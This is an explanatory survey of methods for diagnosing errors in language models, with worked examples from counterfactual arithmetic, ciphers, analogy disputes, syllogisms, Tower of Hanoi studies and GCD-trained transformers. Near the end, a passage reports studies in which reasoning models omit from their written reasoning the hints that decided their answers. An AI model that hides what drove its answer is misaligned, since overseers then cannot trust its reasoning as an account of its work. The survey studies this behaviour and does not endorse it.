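An investigator can change a convention of a task so that the familiar procedure gives a predictable wrong answer. Unlike regrouping the digits of a sum, which changes only how the model reads the problem, this changes the right answer. If the model gives the predicted wrong answer, it has made a *default intrusion*, meaning it has answered the ordinary version of the task instead of the altered one. Researchers often call the altered versions counterfactual tasks. They take a task the model does well, change one convention, check separately that the model understands the change, and then examine its wrong answers.

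### Adding in base nine

Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In 58 + 36, the right column is 8 + 6, which makes fourteen, or one nine and five units, so its digit is 5 and 1 carries. The next column is 5 + 3 + 1, which makes nine, so its digit is 0 and 1 carries again. The answer is 105.

A model that adds in decimal despite the instruction will answer 94. A model that uses base nine for the units column and decimal for the next will answer 95, which isn't a base-nine number. The table shows these three procedures on four items.

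| Item | Base nine throughout | Decimal throughout | Base nine in the units column only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 14 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 62 + 35 | 107 | 97 | 97 |
| 47 + 25 | 73 | 72 | 73 |
| 58 + 36 | 105 | 94 | 95 |

The first item is useless for diagnosis because no column reaches nine, so the answer is the same in decimal and base nine. This is true of about 24 per cent of two-digit sums with random digits, so a model that ignored the instruction completely would still score about 24 per cent. The second and third items each distinguish only one procedure from the other two, while 58 + 36 gives a different answer under each procedure.

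Other faults would produce other answers to 58 + 36. A model that converts both numbers to decimal and adds them but doesn't convert the total back will answer 86. One that reads both numbers as decimal, adds them and converts the total to base nine will answer 114.

Some altered items have no default answer. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in several bases. In base eight, 14 + 57 = 73, but a model adding in decimal would answer 71. In base sixteen, where the letters A to F stand for ten to fifteen, EC + DD = 1C9. Decimal addition can't be applied to those letters, so a wrong answer to this sum isn't evidence of intrusion.

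An answer of 94 shows which convention the model used but not how it added, since both long addition and a heuristic ensemble can produce 94. An answer of 95 is more informative because it is hard to reach without treating the columns separately.

### Counting intrusions

Suppose an investigator gives a model N items on which the default answer is wrong. The model makes E errors, and D of them match the default. The *default-intrusion rate* is D/N, the share of all answers that match the default. The coverage of the default procedure is D/E, the share of errors that match the default. Like any coverage figure, it can be corrected for chance matches, which gives (D/E − m) / (1 − m), where m is the rate of such matches.

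On altered tasks m can be large, because the default answer is often close to the right one. For 47 + 25 in base nine, the right answer is 73 and the default, base-ten answer is 72. A model that adds in base nine but is sometimes off by one in the units digit, equally often in either direction, will give the default answer in half of its errors. If 30 of its 40 errors on such items match the default, the raw share is 75 per cent but the corrected share is 50 per cent.

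One way to estimate m is to count answers such as 74, which is as close to 73 as the decimal answer is. Items like 58 + 36 are better still, because their right and default answers differ in every digit. Yes-or-no questions are the worst case because every wrong answer matches the default, so m is 1 and the formula gives no result.

### From GPT-4 to models that reason

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess and guitar chords. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2, all long superseded. For arithmetic, they used 1,000 two-digit sums in each base and kept only sums whose answers differed from the decimal ones. This removes items like 23 + 14, but different procedures can still give the same answer on some of the remaining sums. With random digits, the units-only procedure would match decimal addition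 on about 41 per cent of the remaining base-nine sums and correct base-nine addition on another 19 per cent.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how often it could name the next number in that base.

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Next-number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
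| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

The next-number check tests whether a model can follow the instruction to use base nine. In base nine, 18 is followed by 20, but 10 is followed by 11, as in decimal. The check was split evenly between these two kinds of number, so a model counting in decimal would score 50 per cent. GPT-4 clearly passed. Claude scored 47.5 per cent and PaLM-2 53.5 per cent, so their near-zero accuracy on base-nine sums may show only that they did not follow the instruction.

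GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since text about bases 8 and 16 is more common. They also stress that GPT-4 still did worse in base 9 than in decimal after seeing worked examples. The 50-point gain from those examples is just as important for diagnosis, because sixteen examples are unlikely to have taught GPT-4 to add. It probably had most of the procedure already and needed help to apply it.

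Accuracy alone can't show why GPT-4 failed at base-nine addition. It could have added in decimal, switched bases partway through, or made ordinary mistakes on an unfamiliar task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-nine addition may also be slightly harder, because its sums have more digits on average. The cause is similarly unclear in the programming task. When they told GPT-4 that a version of Python numbered list positions from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5 to 24.8 per cent, even though it passed 91 per cent of simple checks on the new numbering.

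Reasoning training has not removed the problem, at least in small models. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on questions whose premises contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent for a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper concludes from this drop and from the models' written reasoning that the models were reciting what they had memorized, but a count of how often they gave the familiar answer would have been stronger evidence.

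*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses a design that could supply such a count. It gives base-seven sums to DeepSeek, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models and samples 32 answers to each sum. For 6 + 5, the right answer is 14 and the decimal answer is 11. With 32 samples, an investigator can distinguish a model that always answers 11 from one that does so occasionally.

### Likely words and common ciphers

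A model can give a familiar answer to an altered task because the task resembles a common one, or because the answer itself is a common piece of text. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy separated these effects in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, CAT becomes FDW.

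In one experiment, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B had to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time, at every shift from 1 to 25. The correct answers ranged from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". All had exactly two tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer, so differences in tokenization were unlikely to explain the results. Each possible influence on the models' answers predicts a different pattern of accuracy.

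| Influence | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | Perfect at every shift |
| Noise in each small step | Lowest at 13, where letters have farthest to move in either direction |
| Memorization | Highest at 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers |
| Preference for likely text | Higher for common words than for nonsense |

When GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again as the shift approached 25. Making the decoded string more likely raised accuracy from 26 to 70 per cent. In a statistical model that included all these influences, noise, memorization and the probability of the decoded text each had a significant effect.

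GPT-4 averaged only 32 per cent on the letter task but was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers. It could therefore carry out the shifts, although the number task did not require it to work out each letter's position in the alphabet.

The written steps show the intrusions directly. GPT-4 may decode the letters as S, T, A and Z but still answer STAY. The table shows how many times per 100 strings the final answer differed from the steps.

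| | Shift 4, common words | Shift 4, nonsense | Shift 13, common words | Shift 13, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps, right answer | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

With common words, GPT-4's preference for likely text often led it to the right answer despite errors in its intermediate steps, but with nonsense it more often led to a wrong answer after correct steps. Corrections of faulty steps were more frequent at a shift of 13, possibly because GPT-4 could also go directly from the coded text to a memorized answer. Examining only wrong answers would miss most of the preference's influence here, because it also produced right answers.

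Some of the noise looks more like a procedural bug. To undo a shift of 22, one can go back 22 places or forward 4. At shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters clustered where moving the shorter distance in the wrong direction would lead. If Y stood for C, for example, it would go back four places and write U instead of C.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran similar tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely outputs to 92 per cent for the most likely. But the effect of a task being uncommon seemed to have disappeared. For example, the model formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words.

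Near-perfect scores leave little room for differences to appear, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones. Reasoning length can therefore show that an altered task is harder for a model even when accuracy doesn't.

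### Dogs with five legs

The clearest measurements of how often models give default answers come from tests with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added a leg to realistic AI-generated pictures of animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags and game boards. They then asked five models, including the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, to count the altered features. All five were perfect on the unaltered pictures, but on the altered ones they averaged 17 per cent accuracy and gave the default answer 76 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly.

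Roughly nine in ten of the wrong answers therefore matched the default. But a model that miscounts a dog's five legs by one has an even chance of answering four. If all unrelated errors were of this kind, the corrected share would still be about 80 per cent. (This is approximate, because the averages include yes-or-no questions about optical illusions.)

The correction matters more for another of their tests, in which one cell of a grid broke the pattern around it. About 56 per cent of wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. Correcting for the same 50 per cent chance rate reduces that share to 12 per cent, so most of these errors could be plain miscounting.

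Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy to 38 per cent and cut default answers to 35 per cent. This suggests the familiar setting prompted the default answers, though removing it may also have made the features easier to see. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by two to six points. The models' visual components seem to have registered the extra legs, because simple probes could read the right number from those components 95 per cent of the time.

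As the models reasoned for longer, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent and then declined, while default answers kept becoming rarer. The decline came from other mistakes, which accuracy alone could not distinguish from a return to the default.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Most people say that if *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many such analogies. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) questioned whether this ability extended beyond familiar material.

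Their later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), gave people and GPT models alphabets with some letters moved or with symbols in place of letters. One alphabet swaps *b* and *u*, so *b* follows *t*. The *ijkl* problem has the same answer in this alphabet as in the ordinary one, so it can't reveal an intrusion, but a problem with *qrst* can. The right answer is *qrsb*, whereas the ordinary alphabet gives *qrsu*. A model that just copies the final *e* from the example will answer *qrse*. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) lists this kind of literal rule among the errors in Lewis and Mitchell's work.

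On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 per cent across all the alphabets, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 and 45 per cent for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed about the same as the alphabets got stranger, while the models' accuracy fell. The models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, so they could follow the changed order.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that these problems require a model to count positions in a list, which language models do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people. It used the code mainly to find the letters' positions.

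Webb and colleagues also examined GPT-4's 50 remaining errors and found that 23 followed a valid rule other than the intended one. In one shuffled alphabet, *xklyw* becomes *xylkw* when sorted, and the task is to change *hrqaj* in the same way. The intended rule, sorting, gives *jrqah*, but the example also fits swapping the second and fourth letters, which gives *haqrj*. That answer isn't a default intrusion, because it doesn't depend on the ordinary alphabet. In their analysis, such errors made up 39 per cent of human errors and 46 per cent of GPT-4's.

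The experiment with code is good evidence that GPT-4 could find and apply the rules, but it doesn't show that counting was the obstacle. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only its answer, whereas with code it usually wrote out its reasoning too, which could have helped by itself. Another nine of the 50 errors came from problems that extended a sequence by skipping a letter. GPT-4 didn't use code to measure the gap and continued with the next letter. Webb and colleagues treat this as trouble with counting, but an intrusion could produce the same error, since the next letter is the usual way to continue a sequence.

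Counting doesn't easily explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They tested GPT-4 and people on grids of digits with one entry missing, normally at the bottom right. Moving the gap elsewhere cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81 to 48 per cent, while people scored 72 and 77 per cent respectively. GPT-4 could correctly locate the gap in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its accuracy, so it seems to have depended more on the usual layout than on the digits.

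Studies of models' internals offer some support for Webb's side. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that reasoning in these networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that develop during training. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to letter analogies but reports uneven performance. After two examples, the models could usually replace a letter with the next one in the alphabet. When the task was to replace the first letter with the one before it in the alphabet, a Gemma model got that letter right only 24 per cent of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. A model can evidently have a general mechanism that still works much better in the familiar direction.

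### Habit or a missing procedure

People fall back on habits too. Someone in a hurry might say that 58 + 36 in base nine is 94 and correct it a moment later, and nobody would conclude that they can't add in base nine. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people's accuracy dropped sharply on harder analogies that used symbols instead of letters. People working under a time limit scored from about 45 to 96 per cent on Vo and colleagues' pictures.

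Wu and colleagues answer this objection with a distinction from linguistics between competence, what someone is able to do, and performance, what they do on a given occasion. They expect that people with enough time could usually adapt to the altered tasks, but they didn't test this. Similarly, a default intrusion shows that a model used the familiar procedure on that occasion, but the model may still have a more general one.

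An investigator can test whether a model lacks a general procedure or just fails to use it by making the procedure easier to use and seeing whether the intrusions stop. GPT-4's large gain from worked examples in base nine and its success with ciphers written in numbers both suggest that it had a procedure it wasn't using reliably. With altered pictures, telling the models to rely only on the image or to check their answers barely helped, and showing them examples of altered animals didn't help at all. Intrusions that persist through such changes are stronger evidence that the model lacks a usable general procedure, but Wu and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out that a better prompt would work.

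## Error patterns in logic problems and step-by-step reasoning

The digits of a wrong sum give clues to how the model made the mistake, but many logic problems have only two possible answers, so a single wrong answer reveals almost nothing. Investigators have to study which problems a model gets wrong. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can also look for the first faulty step.

### Shortcuts based on shared words

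One of the clearest early diagnoses concerned *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network could get this right by understanding both sentences, or just by noticing that the second uses only words from the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) stated three such shortcuts in advance and built HANS, a test on which each one fails.

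The broadest shortcut is to accept any conclusion whose words all appear in the premise. A narrower one requires the words to form an unbroken sequence in the premise, and the narrowest requires that sequence to be a complete phrase or clause. The table gives a false conclusion that fits each shortcut. The last column shows how often BERT, a leading language network of the time, correctly rejected conclusions of that type.

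| Premise | False conclusion | Shortcuts that accept it | BERT correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors | Shared words | 16% |
| The senator near the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced | Shared words, unbroken sequence | 4% |
| If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist | The actor slept | All three | 16% |

McCoy and his co-authors expected networks to learn these shortcuts because they usually worked in MNLI, a popular training set with 2,158 examples that supported the broadest shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. The researchers trained four networks on MNLI and tested them on 30,000 new sentence pairs. The networks accepted nearly all the true conclusions, but most of their accuracy scores on the false ones were below 10 per cent, while guessing would have given 50.

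This lopsided pattern identifies the shortcuts, because if the sentences had merely been hard, accuracy should have fallen on true and false conclusions alike. People recruited online found the sentences hard, but they scored 75 per cent on the true conclusions and 77 per cent on the false ones, so the shortcuts don't explain their errors.

However, a network that accepted everything would produce the same pattern as one that used shared words. BERT's 84 per cent accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions shows that it didn't accept everything there. But every pair in HANS fits the broadest shortcut, so something else about these simple, formulaic sentences could have led the networks to accept them. Similar sentences with few shared words would have tested this.

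The errors also don't fit any one shortcut exactly. BERT never rejected a conclusion that swapped the subject and object, as in the table's first row. But given "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", it rejected "The actor saw the doctor" 39 per cent of the time.

Adding examples like those in HANS to the training set removed most of the errors but sometimes created new ones. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences with false conclusions but none with true ones. After this training, BERT rejected every true conclusion from a passive sentence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had learned another shortcut, which was to reject any conclusion drawn from a passive sentence.

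### When the conclusion is believable

People often accept a bad argument because they already believe its conclusion, a tendency called *belief bias*. Psychologists study it with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises. A syllogism is valid if the premises guarantee the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. The table compares correct logic with a candidate procedure based only on whether the conclusion is believable.

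| Syllogism | Logic | Belief only |
|---|---|---|
| All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | Valid | Valid |
| All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk | Valid | Invalid |
| All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | Invalid | Valid |
| All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects | Invalid | Invalid |

Syllogisms can distinguish reliance on logic from reliance on belief only when the conclusion is valid but unbelievable, or invalid but believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) cite a classic experiment in which people wrongly accepted about 90 per cent of invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. They wrote new syllogisms and gave them to people and to five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM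 2. People and all five models did better when logic and belief agreed.

Neither procedure in the table fits these results. The main error of both people and models was accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. For most of them, validity affected the answer more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Models and people also tended to fail on the same syllogisms, even among those matched for validity and believability, though this may be because some logical forms are harder for any reasoner.

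Lampinen and colleagues found that belief had no reliable effect on models' answers to simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. It had a substantial effect on the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7. The right choice is D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that drinkers of alcohol must be at least 21. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules.

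Belief bias is much weaker in the best recent models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models and measured how much less accurate each was on items where logic and belief conflict than on items where they agree. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points for the best models and reached 46.9 for one of the weakest.

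The large gaps are hard to interpret, because half of the 160 syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted all nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. A model that judged every ordinary syllogism correctly but rejected every nonsense one would have a gap of 49 points without any belief bias. The mistake can also make bias look smaller. A model that judged ordinary syllogisms only by whether their conclusions were believable, and judged every nonsense one correctly, would have a gap of only 51 points instead of 100.

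A 2026 competition on syllogisms rewarded systems for both accuracy and freedom from belief bias. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), combines neural networks with symbolic logic in a modular method. Another, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), combines five votes and uses a formal logic program when they split three to two. It also cites evidence that attention heads carrying beliefs interfere with the circuit that models use for syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes work that also found the bias across many rules of propositional logic, which deals with words like "and", "or" and "if".

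Problems with more than two possible answers allow a more specific diagnosis. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a formal theory of human reasoning to generate problems that should lead people to particular fallacies, then checks whether models' errors match those fallacies. Like HANS, it predicts the errors before testing the models.

### Sorting the errors in written steps

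When a model writes out its steps, investigators can check each one separately. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represented a procedure as a *computation graph* that links each value to the earlier values that produced it. For 7 × 49, the procedure multiplies 7 × 9 to get 63, writes the 3 and carries the 6. It then multiplies 7 × 4 to get 28, adds the 6 to get 34, and writes 34 in front of the 3 to get 343.

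They sorted errors into three types. A *local error* is a miscalculation from correct inputs. A *propagation error* is a correct calculation from a wrong input. A *restoration error* is a step that reaches the right value through a wrong calculation. The table shows all three in two invented attempts at 7 × 49.

| Step | Correct | Wrong answer | Right answer from wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
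| 7 × 4 | 28 | 26 (local) | 26 (local) |
| Add the carried 6 | 34 | 32 (propagation) | 32 (propagation) |
| Join to the 3 | 343 | 323 (propagation) | 343 (restoration) |

(The definitions leave out a step that goes wrong from an input that was already wrong, such as 26 + 6 = 33.)

Dziri and her co-authors applied this to GPT-4, which had seen worked examples, and to a version of GPT-3 trained on written steps. The tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum. Early steps were almost always correct, but the share of fully correct steps fell sharply towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. The researchers conclude that the models could perform single steps but not combine them correctly.

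A large number of propagation errors is weak evidence that a model cannot follow a procedure. If the model slips at the third step of a ten-step chain, it makes one local error and seven propagation errors, even if it carries out each later step correctly on the number it received. A better measure of whether it can follow the procedure is how often it goes wrong when its inputs are right.

Dziri and colleagues found other evidence that the models relied on familiar patterns. The partial calculations needed for problems the models got right appeared more often in the training data than those needed for problems they got wrong. This fits case-based reasoning, though common calculations may also be easier.

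Restoration errors are the most puzzling because they suggest that the answer did not come from the written steps. They were frequent in the puzzles and the number-choosing task. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from its training on written steps, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed at least one wrong step. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized products from its earlier training on ordinary text. But there are 810,000 multiplications of this size, and few can be common in text, so the model may have calculated some of the answers without relying on the steps it wrote.

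### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 researchers disagreed publicly about what errors in a long written solution reveal. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and checked every move with a simulator. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models' accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

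In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' failures to the tests. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room to list the moves for at most 12 or 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi, and some models stopped early with a note that the list would be too long. The original study also counted models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve 15 disks instead of a list of moves, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

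The complaint about the river puzzle was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger versions, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Their best reply to the objection about output limits was the position of the first wrong move. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, it typically came around move 40. With ten disks, which take 1,023, it came within about the first 100. Forty moves need only about 400 tokens, so the models made an error long before they ran out of space. Lawsen notes that accuracy collapsed well below the theoretical limit and attributes this to models stopping before they had to, but stopping early can't explain an illegal move in a list that continues.

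An early error doesn't show that the model lacks the procedure, however. A constant error rate of 2.5 per cent per move would put the first error at move 40 on average. But at that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so the error rate must rise, either with the number of disks or as the list of moves gets longer. The first 31 moves of the shortest eight-disk solution are the five-disk solution with two pegs swapped, so an investigator could separate these explanations by comparing error rates on those moves in the two puzzles.

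Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, which suggests that the number of disks matters. Random sampling isn't the main cause of the failures, because DeepSeek R1 solved 18.2 per cent of 8-disk puzzles when sampling and none under greedy decoding.

The simulator also flagged only illegal moves. A model that started by moving the smallest disk to the wrong peg could transfer the whole stack to the wrong place without breaking a rule, so the first illegal move may come well after the model's first mistake.

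Other results suggest that the models had difficulty carrying out the procedure, not finding it. Giving them the algorithm didn't help in Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, where rows of red and blue pieces have to change places. *A model of errors in transformers* reports the same kind of decline with randomly relabelled disks and attributes it to accumulated noise. Lawsen's programs show that models could state the algorithm, although they may have memorized such a well-known program.

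### Errors that return at the same step

A single long solution shows where one run failed, but not whether the model would fail there again. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this by supplying the strategy and asking for one move at a time, with 25 or more attempts at each position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred in at most 8 per cent of attempts at any step. It usually erred by choosing the wrong move, and the errors were scattered enough for voting to remove them, as in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

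Checkers Jumping gave a very different pattern. Most steps were nearly error-free, but on large boards o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time. Even with voting, o4-mini solved 76 per cent of puzzles with 11 pieces of each colour, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13.

When a piece joined a long row of its own colour, o4-mini's wrong boards tended to be missing one red piece, making them too short, while GPT-5.2's tended to have an extra blue piece, making them too long. These errors are close to procedural bugs, because the exact wrong board can be predicted from them. The difficult steps differed between models, so the puzzle alone can't explain why those steps were difficult. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces to make the rows easier to copy, but have not tested this.

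Even these faults depended on where the model started. On a board with 15 pieces of each colour, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only half the time when it started at that step, but every time when it started two steps earlier and wrote several moves in a row. Testing steps in isolation can therefore create errors that would not occur in a longer solution.

### Whether the model used the steps it wrote

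All of this assumes that the written steps produced the answer. That assumption can be false, as GPT-4 showed when its cipher answers sometimes contradicted the letters it had just decoded. The restoration errors in multiplication are another example. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks in recent models for "epiphenomenal" reasoning, meaning written steps that have no effect on the answer.

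Models may also leave out of their written reasoning what decided their answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The written steps of a long calculation may be more reliable, because a model may need to write down intermediate results to finish the calculation, whereas it can use a hint without mentioning it.

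An investigator can test whether a model depends on a written step by changing that step and letting the model continue. In the 7 × 49 example, they could replace 28 with 26. If the model then answers 323, it is using the written numbers. If it answers 343 without comment, it is getting the product some other way, so the errors in its written steps are poor evidence of how it multiplies.

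## Small networks whose errors reveal the rule they follow

Small networks that learn one arithmetic task and give only the answer produce no written reasoning that can mislead an investigator about how they reached it. Studies of these networks have produced some of the most complete diagnoses from inputs and outputs alone. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, found that the wrong answers of networks trained on matrix problems usually kept important mathematical properties of the correct solution. Two later studies predicted what the wrong answers would be.

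### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to calculate the GCD. Each network received random pairs of numbers from 1 to a million, written as digits in a chosen base, and had to write the GCD in the same base. There are a trillion such pairs, so very few of the test pairs could have appeared in training.

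Random pairs mostly have small GCDs. The probability that the GCD is k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61 per cent for 1, 15 per cent for 2 and 0.6 per cent for 10. Charton therefore used two test sets of 100,000 pairs each, one random and one with about 1,000 pairs for every GCD from 1 to 100.

A network using base 10 got 84.7 per cent of the random pairs right, but recognized only 13 of the 100 GCDs in the second set. Its errors on the other 87 were almost perfectly regular. Whenever the true GCD was 15, the network output 5, and whenever it was 7, the network output 1. The table shows the usual outputs of networks using three different bases.

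| True GCD | Base 2 | Base 10 | Base 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 35 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Charton summarized the behaviour in three rules:

1. A network gives the same answer to almost all pairs that have the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number on its list of correct GCDs that divides the true one.

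In base 10, the list is 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. The largest of these that divides 15 is 5, and the only one that divides 7 is 1.

The rules also predict the network's overall accuracy. Adding up the frequencies of all products of 2s and 5s gives

(6/π²) × (4/3) × (25/24) = 84.4 per cent

which is very close to the measured 84.7. (A formula in the study's appendix gives 88.6 per cent for base 10 and 80.3 for base 15, but it combines the primes incorrectly. Adding the frequencies for base 15 gives 71.2 per cent, and the network scored 71.7.)

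### Why the base matters

In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether 2 or 5 divides it, and the last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. Divisibility by 3 or 7 depends on every digit. In base 2, the zeros at the end of a number show which powers of 2 divide it. For example, 8 is 1000 and 12 is 1100, so both end in at least two zeros, and their GCD is 4. In base 30, the last digit shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides a number.

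The best bases are therefore those with many small prime factors. In base 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the network got 38 of the 100 GCDs right. In base 31, a prime, it got only 1 and 31 right, and its accuracy on random pairs was 61 per cent, about what it would have scored by always outputting 1. Making the networks larger hardly helped. In base 30, a network with 300,000 parameters scored 93.3 per cent and one with 714 million scored 93.4.

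With large bases and much longer training, networks also learned some small primes that don't divide the base. A base-1000 network had learned the same 13 GCDs as the base-10 network after 84 rounds of 300,000 examples, and then seemed to stop improving for about 100 rounds. Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2 per cent in round 188 to 93 per cent in round 193. By round 220 it had also learned the products of 3 and the GCDs it already recognized, which brought the total to 22. For example, it now answered 15 for pairs with a GCD of 15, instead of 5.

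Charton compares this process to a sieve, because each new prime splits the existing groups of pairs into those it divides and those it doesn't. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a GCD, instead uses repeated division with remainders. No small change to Euclid's algorithm would produce these errors, so an investigator who tried only faulty versions of it would have missed the rule.

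Charton also trained networks on many more small numbers, which raised the number of correct GCDs in base 10 from 13 to 48. The best networks trained this way still made predictable errors. Three of them answered 1 when the GCD was any prime from 29 to 97. They answered 14 when the GCD was 98, because they had learned 2 and 7 but not 49.

### How balanced training breaks the rules

Large GCDs are rare in random pairs, so Charton trained networks in base 10 on data in which every GCD from 1 to 100 was equally common. The networks still grouped pairs by the divisors they could detect, but their answer for each group kept changing. One network answered 1 to pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9 in round 266, then 73 in round 268, 7 in round 269 and 13 in round 270. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent in two rounds. The number of GCDs it got right stayed roughly the same,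 because its answer for a group was usually correct for one GCD in that group.

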